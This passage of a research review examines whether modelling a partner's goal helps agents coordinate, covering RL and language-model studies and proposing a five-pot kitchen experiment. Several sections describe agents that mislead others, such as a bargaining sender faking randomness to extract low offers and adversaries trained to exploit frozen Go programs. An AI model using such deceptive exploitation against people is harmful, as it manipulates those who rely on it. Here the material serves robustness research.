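When there were few goals and the agent saw little of the route, assuming the demonstrator was efficient worked at least as well as learning its habits, even when it was inefficient. GRAIL had an advantage when there were more goals and the agent saw more of the route. Scores also varied considerably between tasks.

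In each test, the same kind of demonstrator produced both the training and test routes. The results therefore show that GRAIL can recognise habits it has seen, which is easier than coping with new ones. The trade-off is that a goal model built from recorded habits is closer to a model of strategies and may fail to predict a detour that nobody has demonstrated. Elhadad and colleagues also tested only recognition, with no agent acting on the estimates, and acknowledge that goals outside the list would require additional tools.

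### Goals that fall between known ones

A new goal is less of a problem if it resembles a known one. In *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019) describe each partner by a list of numbers, called its type, which determines its goal and behaviour. They prove that a policy that cannot adapt to the partner's type may do arbitrarily badly, and propose two adaptive methods. AdaptPool trains a best response to each of many types, estimates the current partner's type from its actions, and uses the policy for the nearest type in the pool. AdaptDQN trains a single network that takes the estimated type as an input.

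Suppose the partner's true type is $\theta$ and the ego agent plays the best response $\hat\pi$ to a type at distance $\epsilon$ from it. If $\pi^*$ is the best response to the true type, Ghosh and colleagues prove that

$$J_\theta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_\theta(\pi^*)-\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\frac{I\sqrt{2\kappa\epsilon}\;r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The constants $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ limit how quickly the rewards and the partner's behaviour change as the type changes, and $I$ measures how much the partner's actions affect what happens next. For AdaptPool, $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated type plus the largest possible gap between a partner's type and the nearest type in the pool.

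Under the guarantee, the loss disappears as the ego agent's estimate approaches the truth, but the bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, as in their experiments, and a maximum reward of 1, no policy can earn more than 100. If $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are 1, $I$ is only 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25, the formula still allows a loss of 96.

It also assumes that the partner follows a fixed policy that doesn't respond to the ego agent, and that the pool contains a type close to the partner's. The pool probably covers a partner that prefers onions slightly more than any training partner did, but it contains nothing close to a partner that wants to trap the ego agent in a corner.

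In the experiment, a partner moved around a 5-by-5 grid with two kinds of fruit, each worth between −1 and 1 to it. The ego agent had to help collect the valuable fruit without getting in the way. A partner's type was its goal, meaning which fruit it wanted. The researchers trained AdaptDQN on a grid of 81 types and tested it on 441, only 25 of which were in the training set. AdaptDQN and AdaptPool both had much better worst-case returns than three agents that could not adapt. Two of those three avoided both kinds of fruit, so they did no harm but were useless to a partner that wanted some.

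This is stronger evidence for goal inference than most of the studies so far, since the ego agent acted on its estimates and most of the partners' exact goals were new to it. The estimates were sometimes far off, usually when different fruit values led the partner to behave the same way, but the adaptive agents still did better than the others. However, the ego agent had plenty of time to make its estimates, since it updated them once per 500-step episode and the most detailed results come from the thousandth episode with the same partner.

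### Partners that change strategy

An accurate estimate can make the ego agent slow to adapt when the partner changes its goal. In the original two-pot example, the odds on A are $e^{20}$ to 1 after ten left steps. If the partner then switches to pot B and takes nine right steps, the ego agent still gives A a probability of 0.88, so it helps at the wrong pot for all nine steps.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, address this with an agent called TALENTS. It learns to represent strategies from recorded games, sorts them into $K$ groups, and trains one policy that adjusts to the group it is told. During play, it gives each group $c$ a weight $w_c$ and updates the weights after every action $a$ by the partner. Leaving out a setting that controls the speed of learning, the update is

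$$w_c\leftarrow(1-\delta)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c(a)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(a)}+\frac{\delta}{K}$$

where $p_c(a)$ is the probability that group $c$ gives to the action. With $\delta=0$ this is Bayes' rule. A positive $\delta$ takes a small share of the total weight after each step and divides it equally, so no group's weight can fall close to zero.

The same rule would work for goals. With $\delta=0.05$ in the two-pot kitchen, ten left steps raise the probability of A to no more than 0.97. The first right step lowers it to 0.80 and the second to 0.36, and the ego agent then starts helping with B. However, two stray steps in a row are also enough to make it wrongly infer that the partner's goal has changed.

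Li, Shi and colleagues tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and orders that expire. When they replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version with $\delta=0$ kept responding to the first partner's strategy and its reward dropped. With 12 new partners that did not change, TALENTS averaged 431 points across four kitchens. GAMMA, which also trains with partners produced by a learned model, averaged 323, and a single best response to a population averaged 195. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either alternative.

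The ranking reversed in the kitchen whose layout forces the two cooks to rely on each other, where the single best response scored 70, GAMMA 41 and TALENTS 28. Li, Shi and colleagues suspect that an agent trained to accommodate many kinds of partner, including poor ones, does worse when each cook has to stick to a precise role. This kitchen also has no safe routine to use if the estimate is wrong.

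The TALENTS paper argues that a truly new strategy should lower the agent's reward by no more than the difference in reward between the right response and the response to the closest known strategy. That difference can still be large, because TALENTS judges closeness by how well a group of known strategies predicts the partner's actions, and two cooks can move in similar ways but need different help. The test partners also came from a procedure that had produced some of the training data, and every partner wanted to cook and deliver food, so the study provides little evidence about new goals.

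### Opponents that mislead the ego agent

The partners so far have been hard to read by accident, but an agent may mislead on purpose if it gains when the ego agent goes to the wrong pot. In the original two-pot example, one false step to the left raises the probability of A to 0.88 and sends the ego agent there. With the "none of these" hypothesis, the deceiver has to waste two steps instead of one, which a patient opponent may still find worthwhile.

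A partner can exploit the extra hypothesis, as Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) found in a bargaining game in *ℵ-IPOMDP*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. The receiver believes the sender is either one of two selfish types, which raise their offers after a rejection, or a type that makes offers at random. The receiver's best response to a selfish sender is to reject low offers. Rejecting a random sender's offers doesn't improve later ones, so a receiver that believes the sender is random accepts whatever it gets.

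A more sophisticated sender, which could simulate the receiver's reasoning, took advantage of this. It opened with a generous offer that a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, and the receiver concluded that the offers were random. The sender then made much lower offers, which the receiver kept accepting. Under the random hypothesis, every offer is equally likely, so a long run of low offers did not count against it. A "none of these" hypothesis that treats every action as equally likely has the same weakness.

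In Alon and colleagues' defence, the receiver checks whether the offers look typical of each type it knows and whether its total winnings are within the range it would expect from that type. It does not try to work out what the deceiver wants. If no type passes both checks, the receiver abandons its model and rejects all further offers, or, in a zero-sum game, switches to minimax play. With one choice of settings, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to make more varied and more generous offers to do so.

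Part of this protection comes from deterrence, which works only on an opponent that knows the receiver will walk away. Strict settings also made the receiver walk away from truly random senders, losing money it could have had. The best settings depended on the kind of sender.

### Adversaries trained against a finished agent

An opponent can exploit the ego agent without understanding its reasoning. It can learn what works by playing against a frozen copy many times, as the extorters did against adaptive agents in the prisoner's dilemma. Gleave and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020 by training adversaries against fixed agents in contests between simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed the same problem in programs that play Go far better than any person.

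In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these protected the programs against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on one broad type that researchers had already found, and even programs that had trained against this type remained vulnerable to them.

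These adversaries use a new strategy to pursue a known goal, which in Go, as in poker, is to win. Goal inference would therefore not have helped the Go programs.

No published study appears to train an adversary against an already trained agent with an explicit goal model and compare the damage with what a similar adversary does to the same agent without one. Alon and colleagues come close, but their deceiver already knows how the receiver reasons and plans against it, rather than learning from play. Researchers have trained adversaries against StarCraft teams, but the agents in those teams had beliefs about which teammate was faulty or how much harm it was doing, not about its goal. *SOM* (2026) describes OEOM, a method that keeps generating varied opponents while the agent trains, but this does not show how much damage an adversary trained afterwards would do.

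Goal modelling could make an agent more or less robust to a partner whose goal or strategy lies outside the model. A goal estimate gives an adversary one more thing to manipulate, and a policy that relies heavily on the estimate will respond strongly to errors in it. But an agent with a goal model can also detect that its opponent's behaviour fits none of the goals in the model, which gives it a reason to switch to a safer policy before it has lost much.

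## Do language-model agents coordinate better when they state a partner's goal?

A language model can write its guess about a partner as an ordinary sentence, such as "the other cook is washing plates". Researchers can delete the sentence, or replace it with a true or a false one, and see how the agent's behaviour changes. The model has also learned a lot about human goals from text, so it can propose ones that no designer listed.

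Most language-model agents also receive no training on the game they play. In Petran and Edelkamp's foraging game, the goal model helped partly by making training steadier, but an untrained agent can benefit from guessing its partner's goal only during play. However, writing the guess takes extra computation, which might help for reasons unrelated to the partner. A fair comparison would therefore be with an agent that uses the same amount of computation on something other than a guess.

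A stated guess may also have no effect on what the agent does. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. A model can be much better at the first than the second. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM* (2026), Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of questions about other agents' beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks that required acting on such beliefs.

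### Scoring written hypotheses

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that writes hypotheses about the other players and keeps those that predict well. The language model, GPT-4, reads a record of past play and proposes an explanation, such as "this opponent always plays rock". It then predicts the opponent's next move under each of its best hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a score $V$, which changes after every prediction:

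$$V\leftarrow V+0.3\,(r-V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a hypothesis scores above 0.7, the agent plans around it and stops proposing new ones. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to pass that threshold. One mistake lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.4, so the agent drops outdated hypotheses much faster than it would with ordinary Bayesian updating. But it also drops a correct hypothesis about an opponent that occasionally acts at random.

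Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multiagent games. The other players were bots the agent had never met, and its instructions did not describe their strategies. The table shows average rewards across each game's scenarios. PlanReAct is nearly the same agent without the partner module, Reflexion is a language-model agent that reviews its own results, and OPRE learned the games through reinforcement learning.

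| Game | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, two players | 44.9 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, eight players | 14.3 | −2.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Cooking in a divided kitchen | 518 | 384 | 365 | 40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 48.8 |

In the kitchen, the partner module helped most when the partner was skilled, raising the reward from 403 to 628. In the prisoner's dilemma, OPRE beat Hypothetical Minds in eight of ten scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE was better at moving around the map to collect resources, which matters even when an agent understands its opponent.

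The comparison did not control for computation. An episode of two-player rock-paper-scissors cost about $10 with Hypothetical Minds, $8 with Reflexion and $4 with PlanReAct. Reflexion earned much less reward at a similar cost, which suggests that spending alone does not explain the result. Within Hypothetical Minds, the most expensive episodes tended to earn less reward, because an agent that finds a good hypothesis early makes fewer calls to the language model.

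The agent mostly inferred strategies rather than goals, since everyone playing rock-paper-scissors has the same goal of winning. This is also true of the follow-up, *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), which comes closest to a test with a true-goal agent. It used seven bots that each followed a rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would beat their own last move. When given a description of the bot's rule, the agent won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. It did nearly as well when it had to choose from a list of all seven rules.

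When the agent had to come up with the rule itself, it won 74 to 77% of rounds against three of the simplest bots but did little better than chance against bots whose rule depended on who had won the last round. Neither considering more hypotheses at once nor making the model's guesses more random helped. A hint about what to watch for raised its win rates against two of the harder bots to 67% and 72%. A language model can in principle propose any hypothesis, but it may never propose the right one, and the agent then has much the same problem as one whose list of possible goals omits the partner's.

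The seventh bot's rule took 352 words to describe, and the agent played badly against it even when given the description. Another bot copied the agent's previous move. The agent often mistook this for an attempt to beat that move, and did worse than chance. When the same language model chose moves without writing any reasoning first, it did better than chance against this bot.

### Using the estimate to interrupt a plan

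A cook that correctly guesses its partner has started washing plates may keep washing plates itself, because it chose that job before the partner did. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting such a guess interrupt the agent's current job.

Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, uses a language model only to choose jobs. A separate program applies Bayesian updating to estimate which job the partner is doing, from a list the researchers wrote by hand. These jobs are short-lived goals, much like the sub-tasks in Bayesian Delegation. If the program has held a confident estimate for several steps and the partner's recent actions are very unlikely given that estimate, the agent stops what it is doing. The language model then chooses a new job with the updated estimate in its prompt.

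Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a version of Overcooked where the cooks make burritos. It played with 12 new partners, which had been trained with rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as chopping or washing plates. The partners therefore had different habits, but all the jobs were on the agent's list. The table shows rewards averaged over three groups of partners. In the divided kitchen, neither cook can finish a dish alone.

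| Agent | Open kitchen | Ring kitchen | Divided kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesBeliefAgent | 1,097 | 467 | 14 |
| Estimate interrupts jobs but is not in the prompt | 1,012 | 437 | 13 |
| Estimate is in the prompt but never interrupts | 854 | 423 | 11 |
| No partner estimate | 790 | 345 | 10 |
| Estimate in the prompt, interruptions on a timer | 1,133 | 443 | 12 |
| ProAgent (language model) | 556 | 248 | 3 |
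| Hypothetical Minds | 486 | 284 | 4 |
| TALENTS (reinforcement learning) | 904 | 1,064 | 42 |

In the open kitchen, giving the language model an estimate of what its partner was doing raised the reward by only 64 points. Using the estimate to interrupt jobs, without showing it to the model, raised the reward by 222 points. Rewards varied widely between runs, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The advantage also depended on the partner, and with one group of partners in the ring kitchen, the agent without any estimate did best.

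An agent can correctly identify its partner's job and still choose an unhelpful one itself. In the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent identified the partner's job 79% of the time, and ProAgent, which also predicts its partner's intentions, did so 78% of the time. When their estimates were right, BayesBeliefAgent still chose or continued an unhelpful job 20% of the time, and ProAgent 41%. But modelling the partner does not explain all of BayesBeliefAgent's higher reward. Without the partner estimate, it still scored 790 to ProAgent's 556, perhaps because its instructions were more detailed.

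The version with a timer had the estimate in its prompt and interrupted its current job at regular intervals, whatever the partner did. It earned about as much as BayesBeliefAgent in the open kitchen, but made about 36 interruptions per episode instead of two. The estimate therefore seems to save computation by indicating when to reconsider, but not to raise the reward above what frequent reconsideration achieves. Goel and colleagues did not test a timer without the estimate, so their study does not show what the partner model adds when the amount of replanning is equal.

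### Training goal inference directly

Another approach is to train the language model to infer its partner's intentions. *Sharing Minds during MARL Training for Enhanced Cooperative LLM Agents* does this with a technique called Mind-Sharing. Two language-model agents learn Hanabi together through reinforcement learning, and each writes down what it thinks the other intends. During training, the correct answer comes from the other agent's own hidden reasoning, rewritten to state what that agent intends, so nobody has to label intentions by listing the possibilities or working them out from behaviour.

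Mind-Sharing improved agents' scores in Hanabi and helped them learn more from a given number of games. The comparison matched the number of games but not the amount of computation, and rewriting the partner's reasoning takes extra processing. The agents' skill at inferring intentions also carried over to cross-play with new partners, but better inference doesn't necessarily mean better coordination.

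The higher score could come from using the inferences during play or from better training. Blanking the inferences in the trained agent, as Petran and Edelkamp did with their goal model, would help separate the two.

Language-model agents can also coordinate without modelling each other. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two models must choose the same word from a list without communicating. When both know each other's profession, they can succeed by picking the word most closely associated with the two professions together, without considering what the other thinks. A high score between similar language models is therefore weak evidence that either is modelling its partner.

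### When stating a prediction makes coordination worse

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of adding and removing a stated prediction. Two agents, a robot and a simulated human, carried out 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. Both ran on the same language model and could not send messages. In some runs, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The researchers also varied whether agents in the same room could see what their partner was doing, and whether they shared what they knew about where objects were. They tested every combination with four language models.

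Predicting the partner's action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. With DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four models, success fell from 82.3% to 75.2% when the agents had neither kind of shared information, and from 82.4% to 80.0% when they had both. The agents mentioned their partners much more often but did not complete more tasks. Each combination was run only once, but a drop in 15 of 16 comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

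Wrong predictions are a plausible cause. Even the best agents correctly predicted the type of their partner's next action only about a third of the time when they could not see the whole house. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch a cup may leave the cup where it is. DeepSeek's loss also shrank as its predictions became more accurate.

Simply letting agents see what their partner was doing worked better. For DeepSeek, this cut the share of unnecessary actions from 38.2% to 28.1%.

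Agents in this study could write at most 250 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision, with or without a prediction, so in that respect it came closer to equal computation than the other studies. But under this limit, writing a prediction may have displaced useful reasoning. The prompts with predictions were also longer and described the partner's possible actions. Most importantly for goal modelling, the agents predicted the partner's next action, which can be much harder to guess than the goal behind it.

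Predictions can also go wrong when an agent misjudges how deeply its partner reasons. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, used a game in which two players score only if they choose different options. An agent that predicted its partner's choice and picked the other option earned the maximum of 75 points with a partner that made no predictions. When both players predicted each other, each expected the other to stay put, so both switched and scored zero. In Overcooked, the matched pair took about 44 steps to finish and the mismatched pair about 96, close to the limit of 100. Mu and colleagues propose an agent that estimates how deeply its partner reasons by checking which assumption has best predicted the partner's actions.

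Asking for this kind of reasoning does not always change behaviour. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), prompting language models to consider what others were thinking did not change how work passed between their teams.

### What carries over from small trained networks

Several findings about small networks resemble findings about language models. Raileanu and colleagues' true-goal agent showed that better inference could still improve results, as did giving language models the true rule in rock-paper-scissors. Wrong assumptions about how a partner behaves worsen results in both settings. Adaptation also helps BayesBeliefAgent and TALENTS little in kitchens where neither cook can work alone. Classifiers recovered partner information from a network's memory, and Goel and colleagues went further by measuring how often an agent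 with a correct estimate failed to act on it.

The central claim for goal models remains untested. In the experiments with Hypothetical Minds, BayesBeliefAgent and Mind-Sharing, researchers did not vary a partner's goal separately from its strategy, so the results cannot show whether a correctly stated goal helps an agent cope with an unfamiliar way of pursuing it. The researchers also did not insert a false goal to see how far the agent would follow it, or train an opponent to manipulate what the agent writes. They did not compare any of the three approaches with an agent that used as much computation but had no partner model, so it is still hard to separate the benefit of stating a partner's goal from the benefit of more computation.

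## Experiments that would separate the three views

No published study seems to have varied a partner's goal and strategy separately while also comparing closely matched ego agents, so supporters of each view can point to results that suit them. A single study could do both, but it would need a small game, six versions of the ego agent, and partners whose goals and strategies the researchers can combine freely.

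Suppose the two-pot kitchen gains three more pots, making one each in red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The pots change places every episode. The partner's goal is to cook at the pot of one colour, and the ego agent can watch the partner walk but can't see its goal. At the twelfth step, before the partner arrives, the ego agent has to choose a job. Taking a plate to a pot earns 10 if the partner is going to cook there and 0 otherwise. A safe job earns 6 whatever the partner does. As in the two-pot kitchen, taking the plate is the better choice once the ego agent is more than 60% sure of the pot.

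### Checking that the task can answer the question

A goal model can help only if the other agent's goal is hidden, affects the best action, and becomes clear in time to act on it. Many popular test games fail at least one of these conditions.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, offer a formal way to check whether differences between partners matter. They treat two partner policies as equivalent if the ego agent has the same best responses to both:

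$$\rho\sim\rho'\iff \mathrm{BR}(\rho)=\mathrm{BR}(\rho')$$

The ego agent then only needs to know which class its partner belongs to. In a short version of Coordination Ring, a standard Overcooked kitchen with a central counter, all partners that play well fell into one class. The cooks needed no prior knowledge of each other, because each could watch the other and respond. In another kitchen, an onion had to go into the pot exactly one step after a tomato. That kitchen had two classes when the cooks could see each other and six when the pot blocked their view.

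*Level of Influence*, a measure from Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, is easier to estimate in larger games. It is the mutual information between the ego agent's reward $R$ and the partner's policy $\rho$, given the ego agent's own policy $\pi$:

$$I(R;\rho\mid\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\rho}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(R\mid\rho,\pi)\,\|\,P(R\mid\pi)\right)\right]$$

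$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distribution of rewards with one partner differs from the distribution over all partners. A value of zero means the choice of partner makes no difference to the reward. In four games, the measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with how much the ego agent gained from training in a larger population, though each correlation is based on only four maps. A high value is not enough for a study of goals, because a slow partner may halve the reward of every ego policy without changing which policy is best.

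In some games, partners matter little. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents in four games, using populations of up to eight, or up to sixteen in one game. Larger populations behaved more diversely in every game, but they produced better agents only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In an apple-harvesting game and a traffic game, agents trained in self-play did just as well.

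The most direct check is to train a true-goal agent and an agent that never sees its partner. In the five-pot kitchen, the first should earn 10 and the second 6. If the true-goal agent scores no higher than the other, the task is unsuitable. The researchers should also compare the true-goal agent with an ordinary agent that has memory. If those two score the same even with unfamiliar partners, memory is enough in this game without an explicit goal model.

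Because the researchers wrote the partners' policies, they can check whether the goal becomes clear in time by calculating exactly what an ideal observer would believe at the twelfth step. If acting on those beliefs earns 9 on average, inference can recover 3 of the 4 points that separate the true-goal agent from the unseeing agent. If it earns barely more than 6, the deadline comes too early. Raileanu and colleagues met a version of this problem in the door game.

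When an agent fails because a situation is unfamiliar, it can also look as if it doesn't understand its partner. Gessler and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always gives the answer. Pairs trained in self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that its own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. In the five-pot kitchen, starting both cooks from random positions would remove much of this problem for all six ego agents.

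### Six matched ego agents

All six ego agents have the same recurrent memory and the same number of weights, and train for the same number of episodes with the same partners. Each has a small prediction network attached to its memory, and its policy takes a map of the kitchen as input. The agents differ only in what the network learns to predict and what appears on the map.

| Ego agent | What it learns to predict | What its policy sees on the map |
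|---|---|---|
| No model | Nothing | A blank map |
| Side task | The partner's pot | A blank map |
| Goal estimate | The partner's pot | The probability of each pot |
| Scrambled estimate | The partner's pot | The same probabilities, assigned to the wrong pots at random |
| Action prediction | The partner's next step | The probability of each neighbouring square |
| True goal | The partner's pot | The partner's real pot |

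For the scrambled agent, we randomly shuffle the map's probabilities among the pots at the start of each episode. A shuffle may sometimes leave a pot's probability in place, but on average the map carries no information about the partner's pot. It still shows how confident the prediction is and when it changes. Because this agent trains with scrambled maps, the experiment avoids a weakness of the blanking test, which gives a trained agent an input it has never seen.

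Each comparison isolates something different.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Side task minus no model | The benefit of learning to predict goals during training |
| Goal estimate minus side task | The benefit of giving the policy an explicit estimate |
| Goal estimate minus scrambled estimate | Whether the benefit depends on marking the right pot |
| Goal estimate minus action prediction | Whether goals are more useful to predict than next steps |
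| True goal minus goal estimate | The cost of mistakes in inference |
| True goal minus no model | The most that better knowledge of the goal could add |

Three of these differences add up to the last one:

$$J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{none}}=(J_{\text{side}}-J_{\text{none}})+(J_{\text{est}}-J_{\text{side}})+(J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{est}})$$

Suppose the no-model agent scores 7.0, the side-task agent 7.4, the goal-estimate agent 8.6 and the true-goal agent 9.8. Of the 2.8-point gap between the first and last agents, training on the side task accounts for 0.4, giving the policy the estimate accounts for 1.2, and errors in inferring goals account for the other 1.2.

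The side-task agent's prediction network and policy share a memory, so what the agent learns about goals can still influence its choices. If it performs as well as the goal-estimate agent and both outperform the agent with no model, learning about goals helps but a separate estimate is unnecessary. This result would partly support both the first and second views.

Raileanu and colleagues already compared agents that had no model of the other agent, predicted its actions, estimated its goal, or were given its true goal. They did not include the side-task and scrambled agents, which are needed to tell whether a benefit comes from better training or from better information during play.

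### Partners with new goals and new strategies

Each partner has one of five goals and one of four strategies. A partner can walk straight to its pot, keep to the walls, stop at the plate shelf first, or pass through the centre of the room. The ego agents train with up to 12 of the 20 combinations.

| Partner's pot | Straight | Along the walls | By the plate shelf | Through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
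| Red | Training | Training | Training | New strategy |
| Yellow | Training | Training | Training | New strategy |
| Green | Training | Training | Training | New strategy |
| Blue | Training | Training | Training | New strategy |
| Purple | New goal | New goal | New goal | Both new |

Four of the eight test partners have only a new strategy, three have only a new goal, and one has both. This separates the effects of strategy and goal, which earlier studies usually changed together or not at all. The partner with both changes also shows whether the effects add up. If a new strategy lowers the ego agent's score by 1 point and a new goal lowers it by 2, a drop of much more than 3 for both together would mean that each change makes the other harder to handle.

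The purple pot is in the kitchen throughout training, but no training partner uses it, so the prediction network will probably learn to rule it out as a goal. The true-goal agent can still respond to a partner that wants the purple pot, because the map marks the partner's pot by its position and the training pots appear in every position. If the input listed colours instead, the true-goal agent would receive a signal it had never learned to use, and its performance would no longer show how much knowing the goal could help.

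One colour or route may happen to be unusually easy, so each repetition of the experiment should hold out a different one of the 20 possible pairs of goal and strategy. The results then don't depend on a single choice, and this requires no extra training runs. All six agents in a repetition should have the same pair held out.

Twenty scripted partners are still a narrow sample of possible behaviour. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that adapt to recent play without changing their weights. These agents did moderately better with unseen partners trained by reinforcement learning, as their training partners were, than with hand-written ones, so partners from a different source are a harder test.

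The source of the test partners can change which method looks best. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ranked five training methods by how well their agents played with people in a long-counter kitchen. Its toolkit creates test partners by rewarding agents for particular events, such as picking up a plate, and then selects partners that call for different responses. The methods ranked in the same order with these partners as with people, but the ranking from ordinary self-play partners had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human one. The five-pot study should therefore include some human players or separately trained partners as a check on the scripted ones.

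### Partners that switch or mislead

Another group of test partners heads for one of the four training pots, then turns towards another after six steps. The goals and routes all appear in training, but no training partner switches goals partway. The true-goal map changes as soon as the partner switches, so the true-goal agent can still respond correctly at the twelfth step.

The hardest partner is an adversary trained against an ego agent that has stopped learning. The cooks should be able to walk through each other, and the adversary should have to choose one of the four training pots in secret at the start and cook there in the end, so that it can do harm only by misleading the ego agent. Its reward rises as the ego agent's falls, so it learns routes that suggest the wrong pot. The true-goal agent is a check because it is given the chosen pot whatever route the adversary takes.

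Each ego agent needs its own adversary, trained with the same learning algorithm, number of steps and number of restarts as the others. Otherwise an ego agent might look robust only because its adversary was trained less. The researchers should report the most damaging adversary they find for each ego agent. Testing each adversary against the other five ego agents would show whether it exploits the goal estimate or a weakness they all share. The measured damage is still only a lower bound on the possible damage, since a better adversary might exist.

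None of the six agents is trained for the worst case, so the design tests that view's claim about the risks of goal models but not its proposed remedy. Adding a seventh agent, trained against a changing set of misleading partners, would test the remedy.

### Narrow and varied training populations

The researchers train every ego agent twice, once with a narrow population and once with a varied one. The narrow population has four partners, one for each training pot, and each walks straight to its pot. The varied population has all 12 training partners. Both populations have the same four goals, and agents train for the same total number of episodes with each, so the only planned difference is the variety of strategies. The researchers test both versions of each agent with the same eight held-out partners.

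Comparing how much a goal estimate helps after training with narrow and varied sets of partners would show whether goal models and varied partners are substitutes. If they are, the estimate should help most after narrow training. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in one kitchen, where a model of the partner's position and next action helped more when the training partners were more distinct from one another.

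The closest large comparison is in *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a library for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. It trained three kinds of ego agent with two populations of partners. One kind had no explicit partner model, and the others used LIAM or MeLIBA. The first population contained self-play agents at various stages of training, and the second contained partners trained to follow different conventions.

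In two foraging tasks, all three agents scored about the same. In a small version of Hanabi, both modelling methods did much worse than the agent with no model. In two Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA clearly outperformed the other two agents with either population. The paper suggests that modelling helps there because partners take different roles, such as carrying onions or delivering soup, and each role calls for a different response. This agrees with the check that the partner must affect the best action. But LIAM and MeLIBA predict actions and observations, and the partners did not differ systematically in their goals, so it remains unclear whether estimating the goals would help.

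### Scoring against the best response

A low return may mean that the ego agent played badly or that its partner made a high return impossible. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the return by what an approximate best response earns with the same partner:

$$S(\pi,\rho)=\frac{J(\pi,\rho)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\rho),\rho)}$$

In the five-pot kitchen, the best response to any partner with a fixed pot earns 10. If an adversary picked its pot at random and its actions didn't reveal the choice until the twelfth step, a policy that wasn't given the choice in advance could earn at most 6. An ego agent that earned 3 against this adversary would score 0.5 relative to that maximum, rather than 0.3 relative to 10.

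ZSC-Eval combines the scores with an *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores. This makes the result steadier, but it can leave out the failures that matter most for robustness. If an ego agent scores 0.9 with six partners and zero with two, its interquartile mean is 0.9, its ordinary mean is 0.675 and its worst score is zero. The five-pot study should report the ordinary mean and the worst score for each group of test partners.

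The best response to each test partner also has to be correct. *JaxAHT* estimated its return by training an agent with that partner alone, but agents trained with many partners sometimes earned more than the estimate, so the researchers had to raise the estimates to the best returns they had seen. In a small kitchen, a planning program can calculate the best response exactly once the partner's policy is fixed.

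Estimating the worst score across partners takes many episodes, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be below the true worst score. With 1,000 episodes per partner and returns between 0 and 10, the standard error of each average is at most 0.16.

### What each view predicts

The arguments for the three views imply different results.

| Test | Model goals | Train with varied partners | Prepare for the worst |
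|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal, new strategy | Goal estimate clearly beats no model and action prediction | Little difference after varied training | Goal estimate may raise the average but not the worst score |
| New goal | The lead shrinks, but the safe job prevents a large loss | No model is level or ahead | Goal estimate is often confident in the wrong pot |
| Partner switches | The estimate moves to the new pot in time | Memory adapts as well as an estimate does | Strong evidence for the first pot keeps the goal-estimate agent wrong |
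| Trained adversary | Goal estimate does no worse than no model | Both lose about the same | Goal estimate loses the most |
| Narrow or varied population | Goal estimate helps after either | Its lead disappears with varied partners | Neither population protects against the adversary |

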